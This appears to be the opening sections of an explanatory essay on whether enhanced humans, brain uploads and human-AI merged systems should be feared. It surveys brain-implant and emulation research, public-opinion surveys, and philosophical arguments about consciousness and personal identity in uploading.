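# Should we fear human successors who have modified themselves or merged with AI?

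## What are modified, uploaded and merged successors, and how close are they?

Human successors are beings that descend from humans, by birth, copying or modification, and that may come to hold the power humans hold now. Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed them for decades, usually as part of a wider debate about what happens to humanity if minds much more capable than ours become possible. Most of that debate is about AI that engineers build from scratch. A smaller part is about people who enhance their abilities with genes, drugs or implants, copy their brains into computers, or join their brains to AI systems. Some writers welcome such successors as a way for humans to keep a place in a world of powerful AI, while others fear that successors could treat the remaining humans badly despite descending from humans themselves.

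Whether the fear is rational depends partly on the kind of successor. Each kind would keep different parts of what a human is, and some are much further from existing than others.

### Three routes

An enhanced human is a biological person whose abilities have been raised well beyond the usual human range by genes, drugs or implants. An example would be a woman whose parents picked her embryo out of hundreds for its genes, who takes a drug that strengthens her memory, and who at thirty does better science than anyone now living. Nobody like her exists yet. She would still have had a childhood, and her brain would be living tissue with the same general structure as an unenhanced person's.

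An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would make one. They would first record a living person's brain activity. After the person died, they would chemically preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice under a microscope, and trace each neuron (nerve cell) and synapse (a junction where one neuron passes signals to another). They would use these data to build a model, run it on a computer and give it a simulated or robotic body. The slicing destroys the original brain. A working copy would have the person's pattern of neural connections but none of their cells.

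A merged system is a human brain or upload joined to an AI so closely that they think and act as one agent. An engineer might begin a thought in her own cortex and have an AI finish it, over a link so fast that she could not tell where her part stopped. Controlling an AI with brain signals is not enough to count as merging. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a headband in 2027 that detects a woman's confusion at the labels on a plot and passes it to an AI agent, which redraws the plot. Even in that optimistic story, the AI is still a separate agent acting on her wishes.

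People sometimes say we can trust human successors because they would "share our substrate". A substrate is the physical material a mind runs on, such as living neurons or computer chips, as distinct from how the mind is organised. The claim is true of the enhanced woman, apart from any electronics in her head. It is false of an upload, which runs on the same kind of hardware as an AI and shares only our organisation. A brain merged with an AI has one part made of living neurons and another that shares neither our substrate nor, as far as anyone knows, our organisation. An upload merged with an AI has no living neurons at all. The argument from shared substrate therefore covers only some successors, and anyone who makes it has to say which ones.

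Even the boundary between tissue and machine may blur. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent of 17 November 2026 for an interface made partly of living cells. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals back in. An AI connected through this interface would still run on chips, though, so the living tissue is not evidence about what kind of mind the AI has.

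### From amplification to "the merge"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known early case for the human routes to superhuman intelligence in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways such intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks together with their users might do so, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human intellect directly. He expected one of these to succeed between 2005 and 2030.

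Vinge noticed that talk of superhuman minds nearly always meant AI projects, and he proposed a contrasting approach, which he called Intelligence Amplification. He argued that building up from ourselves ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He counted chess teams of humans and computers, software for group work and the internet as amplification, as well as direct links to the brain.

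He had hoped that this path would also be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a creature that engineers designed from scratch might be gentler. Yet the best future he could ask for was one in which humans became their own successors and treated the unaltered kindly.

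A generation later, technology executives took up the hope. At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, Elon Musk predicted a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence and said the obstacle was mostly bandwidth, the speed at which a brain can exchange information with a computer (Fortune, 2017). He later told an interviewer that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, published a blog post on "the merge" in 2017. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile account, quotes the post's central line, "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Without a successful merge, Altman wrote, humanity would start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. Torres also reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome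 to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

Vinge had offered amplification as an option worth studying. Musk and Altman presented merging as a defence against AI, on the theory that humans who merge stay in charge. Musk started Neuralink in 2016 to pursue merging, and Altman co-founded Merge Labs for the same purpose.

### What brain implants do for their users

The results so far are medical, and they have made a large difference to the patients. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed threads bearing electrodes into the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking of where he wants it to go, which lets him browse the web, send messages, and play chess and video games. Before the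 implant, he had to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth.

*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. An implant let him speak with 99% accuracy over two years of daily use without researchers present, and he works full time.

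In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. More than thirty people had taken part in the company's work by then. Software reads the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement and turns it into a command. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the device is still experimental and does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

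Vance calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg and writes of AI fused into his brain, which overstates what the device does. The implant gives a paralysed man back some of what he could do with a hand. It doesn't improve his memory or reasoning, and a healthy person with the same implant would gain only a second, probably slower, way of moving a cursor. Vinge foresaw roughly this. He thought a link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that adding a high-bandwidth connection to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder.

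### Companies that aim at healthy users

Several firms want to offer brain-computer interfaces to more than just patients. Merge Labs has raised the most of those described here, $252 million according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI was one of the investors. Its announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), promises interfaces with much higher bandwidth than today's that will let "anyone" interact seamlessly with AI. It describes a research programme but reports no results.

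Subsense plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. It aims to start with medical uses and offer a consumer product later. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil joined the company as an adviser in September 2026. In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) describes seeing a cap that did not work and reports that the company's experiments have not gone beyond mice.

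Two other companies want to avoid implants. Conduit, which Bashkansky left OpenAI to join, is collecting large amounts of brain data from outside the skull to train models that turn thought into text. Bashkansky, who has just staked her career on this, predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking. Aleph is working with ultrasound, which can follow blood flow and so, indirectly, the activity of neurons. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows what the company believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. Imaging blood vessels is still some way from reading thoughts. According to the same post, a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is a useful figure even though Aleph is selling an alternative to electrodes. That much data is enough to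 steer a cursor, but a merged system would need far more.

### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the causes inside the system at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this definition, a chatbot that talks like a dead relative is not even a poor upload.

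By the same standard, nobody has yet emulated any animal faithfully. Models of the worm *C. elegans* that join a nervous system to a simulated body reproduce basic behaviours. For the fruit fly, researchers have full wiring maps, called connectomes, and whole-brain models that correctly predict how some feeding and grooming circuits respond. The largest dense map in the mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human map covers a similar volume, or 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

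In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model's connections cannot change with experience, so, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly cannot form a memory. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system. With over 166,000 neurons, it is the largest brain map to date. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that hobbyists soon had it "playing" the video game Doom.

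The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of those whose code he could find, the model did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and some relied on extra training that made the real wiring irrelevant. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) also explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell. An influential fly model from 2024 filled these gaps by giving every neuron identical properties and scaling all the connections by one constant, which its makers tuned by trial and error. It is surprising that this works at all. Mineault's explanation is that wiring largely determines what a fly's brain does, and that brains differ little from fly to fly. Learning plays a much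 larger role in the mammalian cortex, so success with flies is weaker evidence about humans than it looks. An upload of a particular person would have to capture exactly what that person had learned.

A lack of data now limits brain emulation more than raw computing power does. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect single impulses. Researchers have run networks of very simplified neurons, approaching the human brain in size, on large clusters of chips, although memory and the connections between chips still limit such work. Most models leave out the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs.

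Mapping neurons is getting cheaper, but mapping a human brain would still cost trillions of dollars. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost more than eight trillion dollars, and human neurons are much bigger than a larva's. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for human checking of a mouse map alone, though better AI has since sharply reduced the cost of checking. A report by Zanichelli and colleagues estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to that report, says human brain emulation will happen eventually, probably in a few decades.

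### What genetic selection can do

Genetic selection starts with embryos that a couple has produced by in vitro fertilisation. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, the sum of the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. All of that embryo's variants come from its parents, so selection introduces no new ones.

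To estimate how much this could raise intelligence, suppose a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in IQ across the population, where IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The part of IQ that the score captures then has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, or about 3.4 among siblings, who share much of their DNA. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring embryo of ten would exceed its siblings' average by about five points. With a hundred embryos, the gain is only about eight. Real gains would probably be smaller, because some of a score's predictive power reflects the homes in which children grow up. Siblings commonly differ by more than five points, and a gain of that size would fall far short of producing someone like the woman in the example above.

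Repeated selection over generations, or editing many variants in one embryo, could in principle go much further. Editing would require making very many changes to a single genome without harmful errors. Either method produces a baby who must then grow up, so a child born in 2027 would not turn eighteen until 2045.

### The pace of AI

AI is far ahead of all three routes. Systems that anyone can use already do skilled intellectual work for hours, while the most advanced brain model drives a simulated fly and the most advanced implants restore lost abilities. Vinge guessed that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI, which looks wrong for the routes that change the person. His guess holds up better for amplification in his loose sense, which included a scientist at a good workstation, because a great many people now work with AI every day. But those people are using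 a powerful tool and have not been modified themselves.

Enhanced humans, uploads and merged systems would probably arrive after AI had become more capable than any unmodified person, so it is unclear whether enhancement could come in time to matter for safety. The presence of such AI would also put people under pressure to change themselves. Bloomberg describes investors who anticipate AI so advanced that humans will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. AI is also starting to help develop these technologies. Brain mappers use it to trace neurons, and OpenAI expects it to speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device design that Merge Labs depends on.

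## What are people afraid of, and when is a fear rational?

Whether fear of human successors is rational depends on what exactly a person fears. Suppose a woman has decided to become an upload, and her brother, who plans to stay as he is, begs her not to. She fears that the procedure will kill her and that the mind in the computer will be somebody else, while he fears what a society of uploads would do to people like him. Proof that uploads are gentle would reassure him but not her. There are at least four different things a person might fear.

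### Four fears

The woman fears that she will not survive the change. This fear can be rational even if everything else goes well. Suppose the uploads are kind and love music and their friends as much as anyone does, and billions of people stay biological and prosper. The woman will still have died if copying her brain does not preserve her, and philosophers disagree about whether it would.

Her brother fears that successors will harm unmodified people. Suppose a hundred thousand people raise their intelligence far above the human range, remain recognisably themselves, and use the advantage to take over the courts and the best land. They have survived, and so have humanity, art and friendship, but everyone else is poor and powerless.

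Replacement, in which successors live on after unmodified humanity ends, could happen without harm to anyone. Over two centuries, every family might choose uploading, every person might survive it, and the uploads might keep all that we care about in human life. The last biological human would die old and among friends. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go would see no great loss here, but someone who thinks it matters that there are creatures of our kind, who are born and grow old, would. The fear of replacement depends more than the others on what a person has reason to value.

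People also fear that what we value will vanish, or nearly vanish, from the world. Successors who could edit their own motives might remove grief, play and attachment to particular people, because these take up time. If they left a few million unmodified people to live in comfort on an island, nobody would have been hurt and humanity would go on, but friendship would exist only on the island.

A violent takeover could cause several of these losses at once, which is probably why people tend to treat them as one. But reassurance about one loss does not address the others. For example, Vinge's best hope, that amplified humans would treat unaltered humans kindly, answers only the fear of harm.

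### How philosophers judge a fear

A fear is fitting when its object really threatens something the person has reason to value. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) uses the example of a child who fears monsters under the bed. The fear is unfitting because there are no monsters. But a threat can be real even if the harm never happens. A bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing is dangerous even to the people who cross it safely.

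Whether a fear fits the actual danger is a separate question from whether a person has good reason for it. A hiker who mistakes a coil of rope for a snake at dusk has a reasonable fear, but not a fitting one, because the rope is harmless. No human successors exist yet, so nobody can inspect an uploaded mind to see whether it is dangerous. For now, we can only ask whether the evidence supports the fear.

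The strength of a fear should also match how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Someone who loses sleep over a one-in-a-billion chance of being injured by an enhanced human, but drives without a seat belt, fears the smaller risk more. A small chance of an enormous harm, such as the permanent subjection of all unmodified people, can still deserve serious fear.

A fear can also be judged by whether it helps. Fear might lead a government to demand careful tests of brain implants, or lead a paralysed man to refuse an implant that would let him use a computer again. A fear can help without being fitting. A child who falsely believes that a monster lives in the pond will keep away from deep water, and the belief may save her life. Similarly, films about murderous cyborgs might lead to good safety rules without being evidence that cyborgs would murder people.

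The last test is whether the fear is morally acceptable. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued that people often confuse whether an emotion is morally acceptable with whether it is fitting. For example, if a friend has something good that I lack, my envy may be accurate about the situation and still be a nasty thing to feel. It would be a mistake to conclude from the nastiness that my friend has nothing worth envying, and they called this mistake the moralistic fallacy. Yao restates their argument but thinks that many moral criticisms of emotions do not commit the fallacy.

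Suppose that one enhanced person in ten would abuse their power. Fear of enhanced people would then be fitting. It would still be wrong to lock up an enhanced teenager who had done nothing, and perhaps wrong even to let the fear show when speaking to her, but the danger would be no smaller for that. If fear of successors leads to cruelty, that is a reason to restrain the fear, or how people act on it, but it is not evidence about whether successors are dangerous.

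Whether the fear is rational, then, depends mostly on whether it is fitting and proportionate. Its usefulness and morality matter when we decide what to do about a fear we already have.

### Fearing both and preferring one

Even when a fear is proportionate, we need to compare the risk with those of the alternatives before choosing a future. Suppose a woman believes there is a 10% chance of disaster for everyone else if modified humans come to hold power, and a 20% chance if machines do. Suppose also that the disaster would be equally bad in both cases. She has good reason to fear modified humans, since most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, but she has more reason to fear machines. If she must choose between the two, she should choose the modified humans, even though her fear of them is reasonable.

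The same numbers should not reassure an enthusiast, because successors half as dangerous as machines could still be very dangerous. If she could have a world with neither kind of successor for thirty years, at a 1% risk of disaster, she should prefer it to a world with either kind.

The example's conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the disasters are equally bad. If the disaster with modified humans would be three times as bad, perhaps because they would know better how to make people suffer, the expected harm is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from them and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from machines, so machines become preferable. The second is that only one kind of successor arrives. If both do, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Modified humans lower the total risk only if they replace dangerous machines or help control them.

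Musk argues for merging with AI because he thinks staying as we are is more dangerous. Someone could fully accept his argument and still be afraid of merging.

### What surveys have found

Most of the survey evidence comes from the United States, and much of it concerns technologies that fall well short of creating successors. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* covers computer chips that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. Pew surveyed 10,260 US adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Strategic Finance's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI*. Of these, 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure. Most (78%) would not want one themselves.

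Support for brain chips varied greatly with their purpose. About 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured using them against mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured a chip for searching the internet by thought, while 42% opposed it. So most people do not object to electronics in the brain as such.

Pew also asked what people expected to go wrong. About half (51%) thought unwanted changes to the brain would happen a lot, and another 41% thought they would happen some of the time. This worry is close to the fear of not surviving as oneself, although respondents might equally have been thinking of effects such as headaches. Most (57%) expected a wider gap between rich and poor, which is a mild version of the fear of harm, and 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip. Pew did not ask whether people with chips would turn against people without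 them.

News reports made the public sound keener on brain implants than it was. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, wrote that six in ten Americans would consider an implant that they could turn on and off. But 59% of respondents had said only that an off switch would make widespread use "more acceptable" when Pew surveyed them, and only 20% of respondents said they would want the chip.

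The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, has asked about merging more directly in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) covers a round of 1,099 US adults surveyed between May and July 2023. Among those with an opinion, 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72% supported one on "robot-human hybrids". The institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 59% opposed mind uploading.

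Those majorities are large, but the survey did not define enhanced humans or hybrids, and the institute admits that it is unclear what people had in mind. Some may have pictured a film villain and others an ordinary person wearing an advanced headset. Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who supported these bans, along with a ban on sentient AI, tended to see AI as a threat to themselves and to human survival. Some people may therefore oppose merging because they oppose AI.

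One AIMS question gave arguments for and against uploading. Those against were that people who uploaded would stop being really human, that uploading would alter our identities and the kind of life we want, and that it would draw effort away from fixing problems in the real world. These arguments concern survival, replacement and the loss of what we value. None of them is about uploads harming anybody, so a person could accept them all and reject uploading while still thinking that uploads pose no danger to others.

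A smaller study found more favourable views of uploading. For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) recruited 128 people online, who spent an average of 71 minutes on a website about two fictional uploads. Even before they met the characters, slightly more people viewed uploading favourably than unfavourably. They worried that such technology would widen the divide between the privileged and everyone else. This is a small group willing to spend over an hour on the subject, so the national AIMS sample is a better guide to what Americans think. Thornton and colleagues also report that more people became willing to upload if their body were dying. For those people, the alternative is death, whereas Pew's respondents were comparing a chip with life as usual.

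More recent data are about AI in general. The Sentience Institute ran AIMS again in 2025, but its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no new figures on hybrids or enhanced humans. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Of these, 64% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 59% that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. But 66% also thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits.

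In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked US adults about something closer to the fear that what we value will vanish. They expected AI to change many human capacities over the coming decade, mostly for the worse. According to Elon University's *Poll*, the 1,005 respondents were considerably more pessimistic than several hundred experts about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. But the question was about people who use AI, and a person can lose the habit of thinking hard without modifying their brain.

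### Danger or disgust?

Some of these answers look like responses to danger, and others don't. In Pew's survey, 63% said that brain chips for healthy people would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, a view held by 81% of highly religious people and half of the least religious. The phrase could express revulsion, a religious principle, or the sensible thought that brains are complicated and we are likely to break them. At least for AI in general, worry about consequences is much more common than the sense that it violates a natural order. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 70% expected harmful unintended consequences from AI, while only 40% thought it would let us control nature in ways that humans shouldn't.

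Psychologists have looked for disgust more directly in reactions to uploading. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 people in total, one in the United States and three in Finland. Participants read a story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how immoral or irresponsible he had been and filled in questionnaires about their moral attitudes and sensitivities.

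In all four studies, people condemned the scientist more if they gave more weight to purity in moral questions, agreeing for instance that chastity is an important virtue. People who scored high on sexual disgust also condemned the scientist more, in both of the studies that measured it. In a typical item, people rate how disgusting it would be to hear two strangers having sex. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference. Fans of science fiction were more approving.

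These links are real but modest. In the study of 303 Finnish students, participants who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale of sexual disgust approved of the scientist 0.17 points less on average. Purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for only 9% of the variation in approval. Most participants also didn't find the story very disgusting. When Laakasuo and colleagues asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average answer was below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

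Two of the studies were also experiments. In one, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read versions in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the other, 221 visitors read versions in which his heart either stopped or kept beating. Neither where the mind went nor whether the heart stopped affected how harshly people judged him. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. But the first experiment had only about forty readers for each destination, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

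The library study of 221 people is also relevant to the fear of not surviving. People more anxious about death were somewhat more approving of uploading, which fits the idea that they saw it as a way to stay alive. The link weakened once the analysis included moral attitudes and disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more approving of uploading, but they describe a high score on that scale as approval of suicide, so the actual result may be the reverse.

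It is unclear why sexual disgust should matter. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggested that the link might be rational, because digital minds could reproduce by copying themselves, which would make sexuality obsolete. If so, some of what looks like disgust would be a fear of losing something people value. But nobody asked the participants whether they had thought of this, and they seem unlikely to have inferred it from a story about one man. Laakasuo later said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that the group had found the link repeatedly and "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

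*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo 2021) found that people high in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, were more likely to approve of uploading. People who approve of uploading in a story wouldn't necessarily volunteer for it. But if people high in Machiavellianism were also quicker to sign up, the first uploads would be less trustworthy than average, and unmodified people would have a reason to fear them that doesn't depend on disgust.

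A bigger problem is that these studies measured condemnation of a scientist who had threatened nobody, not fear of what he might do next. To separate danger from disgust, researchers would have to vary the danger and see whether fear rises more than disgust does. For example, they could tell some readers that the upload can copy itself a million times and controls a bank.

Proving that the public's fear comes entirely from disgust would not settle whether the fear is fitting. A villager who avoids a well because the smell revolts her may be right that the water is poisonous. But if the smell would revolt her just as much when the water was clean, her fear is not evidence of poison, and somebody has to test the water to find out whether it is safe. Similarly, if people would feel the same disgust toward harmless successors, their fear is not evidence of danger, and the danger has to be assessed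 in some other way.

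## Would you survive becoming one?

The woman who plans to upload is afraid that she will not survive it. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who want to merge with AI should take the same fear seriously. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she points out that microchips may not be able to support consciousness, the capacity to feel and experience things. If they can't, a man who replaced the parts of his brain responsible for consciousness with chips would end his life as a conscious being, even if his body kept talking to his friends. Even if chips can support consciousness, someone who changes enough about himself may die and be replaced by a different person, and in either case other people might not notice the death.

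How much the worry about consciousness applies depends on what a person gives up. Someone who kept a whole, healthy brain and joined an AI to it would keep whatever makes them conscious now. An upload keeps none of the brain, so it would be conscious only if a computer can be.

### Would an upload be conscious?

Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining a gradual upload.

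If tiny machines replaced a man's neurons one at a time, much as in the story Laakasuo and colleagues gave their participants, Chalmers thinks the man would most likely stay fully conscious throughout. Each machine would respond to every signal exactly as the old neuron would have, so the man would behave as he always did and say he felt fine. If the finished upload were not conscious, his consciousness would have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron, or a small part of one, had ended his consciousness entirely. If the loss were gradual, he could at some point have been seeing in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe.

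This is a good argument, but not a proof. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Their brains are malfunctioning, though, while every part of this man's brain does its job. The argument also assumes that a machine can do everything important that a neuron does, and nobody yet knows what that includes.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, agree that the man's behaviour would stay the same but think his experience would fade anyway. In their view, a system can have experiences only if it continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary, as living cells do and computer chips don't. As the chips took over, the man's thoughts might feel more and more mechanical or foreign, until only a talking automaton remained. Bekkers and Ciaunica therefore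 call mind uploading incoherent, though they would accept a self-producing system made of something other than carbon.

They cite artificial limbs as evidence, because many users find them unnatural at first. One described fitting "a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial arm does much less than a real one, so the discomfort is weak evidence about replacement parts that work identically. Their proposed test would provide even weaker evidence, because it cannot distinguish their view from Chalmers's. They say that a person who received an entire silicon brain and reported no change would be evidence against them. But reports are behaviour, and they expect behaviour to stay the same, so the person would report no change whether or not the experience had gone.

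Bekkers and Ciaunica also use the old argument that there's no reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious, since a simulated kidney doesn't filter blood. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) replies that some things do survive simulation. A simulated calculation, for example, is a real calculation. The two sides disagree about whether minds are more like kidneys or calculations, so the kidney comparison assumes what it is meant to show.

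Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, work out what a simulation would have to reproduce besides a brain's behaviour. The machine needs internal states that correspond to the brain's. These states must affect what the machine does, rather than exist only in a programmer's labels, and they must respond as the brain's states would if somebody interfered with them. A film of a brain fails this test, and so does a table that lists the right response to every possible input. An ordinary computer running a brain model might pass or fail, depending on how it is organised. If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any machine that passes is as conscious as the brain it copies.

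The argument depends on that "if", and Kanai and Ma admit that their proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. They do establish that "it's only a simulation" is not a sufficient reason to deny that an upload is conscious. A sceptic has to say what the upload lacks, and Bekkers and Ciaunica say it lacks a body that keeps remaking itself. But their main argument that consciousness needs such a body relies on idealism, the view that experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, in which only 6.6% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward idealism about the external world. Opinion on machines was much more divided, with 39% thinking that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejecting the idea. Neither the woman nor her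 doctors could be confident that her upload would feel anything.

### A loss to the world

If uploads aren't conscious, more than the woman's life may be at stake. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argues in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that uploads could become very powerful, because they might think much faster than we do and copy themselves repeatedly. If unconscious uploads replaced biological humans, human consciousness would disappear, and Baum considers consciousness the most beautiful aspect of humanity. Baum thinks uploads may well be conscious, but sees the chance that they aren't as a reason against uploading.

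Everyone who uploads in the same way shares this risk, unlike the risk of an operation. If surgery kills one patient in ten and a million people have it, about 900,000 survive. But suppose there is a 10% chance that uploads of a certain kind are not conscious, and a million people become uploads of that kind. There is a 90% chance that they all go on having experiences and a 10% chance that none of them does. If everybody becomes an upload of that kind, there is a 10% chance that human experience ends.

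People might not find out whether uploads are conscious. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded and behave normally, few will seriously doubt that the uploads are conscious. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if the uploads behaved the same way and felt nothing, so their confidence would not be evidence of consciousness.

How strong Baum's reason is depends on who uploads. A dying woman risks little, since she is about to lose her consciousness anyway, and billions of conscious people would remain. A healthy population that uploads together risks everything that anyone experiences. (Whether replacement would still be bad if the successors were conscious is a separate question.)

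### Would it be you?

Even if uploads are conscious, the woman still has to ask whether her upload would be her. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him would have the same kind of experiences but be a different person. He would still die if somebody killed him, though the duplicate's survival might be some consolation.

On one theory, a person is a particular living body, or at least a particular brain. If so, uploading kills her, but adding an AI to her intact brain need not. The theory has to allow some replacement of parts, because our neurons constantly replace their molecules. Its defenders have to explain why replacing neurons with chips would be fatal when replacing their molecules is not, and at what point in a gradual upload the person dies.

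According to a rival theory, a person is a psychological pattern of memories, character and ways of thinking, and can move to a new substrate if the pattern continues. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Schneider objects with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to begin a new life in it. After the scan, the android has no tumour, but the man in the scanner is still going to die. Both have Jake's pattern, and they can't both be Jake. Schneider considers also requiring a person to follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner would then be the real Jake, but nobody could survive by being copied into a computer.

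Another view is that the self is an illusion. If so, uploading can't destroy a person, because there is no person to destroy, but nobody survives from one day to the next in ordinary life either. Someone who believed this might still want to upload to create a more intelligent being.

Chalmers uses a man called Dave to show how hard it is to decide whether someone survives uploading. If a scan leaves Dave alive, it is natural to say that he is the man who gets up afterwards and that the upload is someone else. It would be odd if the upload became Dave merely because the scan had destroyed his body, so a destructive upload seems to kill him. But suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so he seems to survive them all. If he survives the replacement over 100 months, he should also survive it over a few hours or seconds, and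 then it is hard to see why replacing everything at once would kill him.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one is wrong. An optimist can say that Dave divides in the first case and survives as both the man and the upload. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is not. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people could survive a gradual upload, which he considers the safest kind, but the method that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is destructive.

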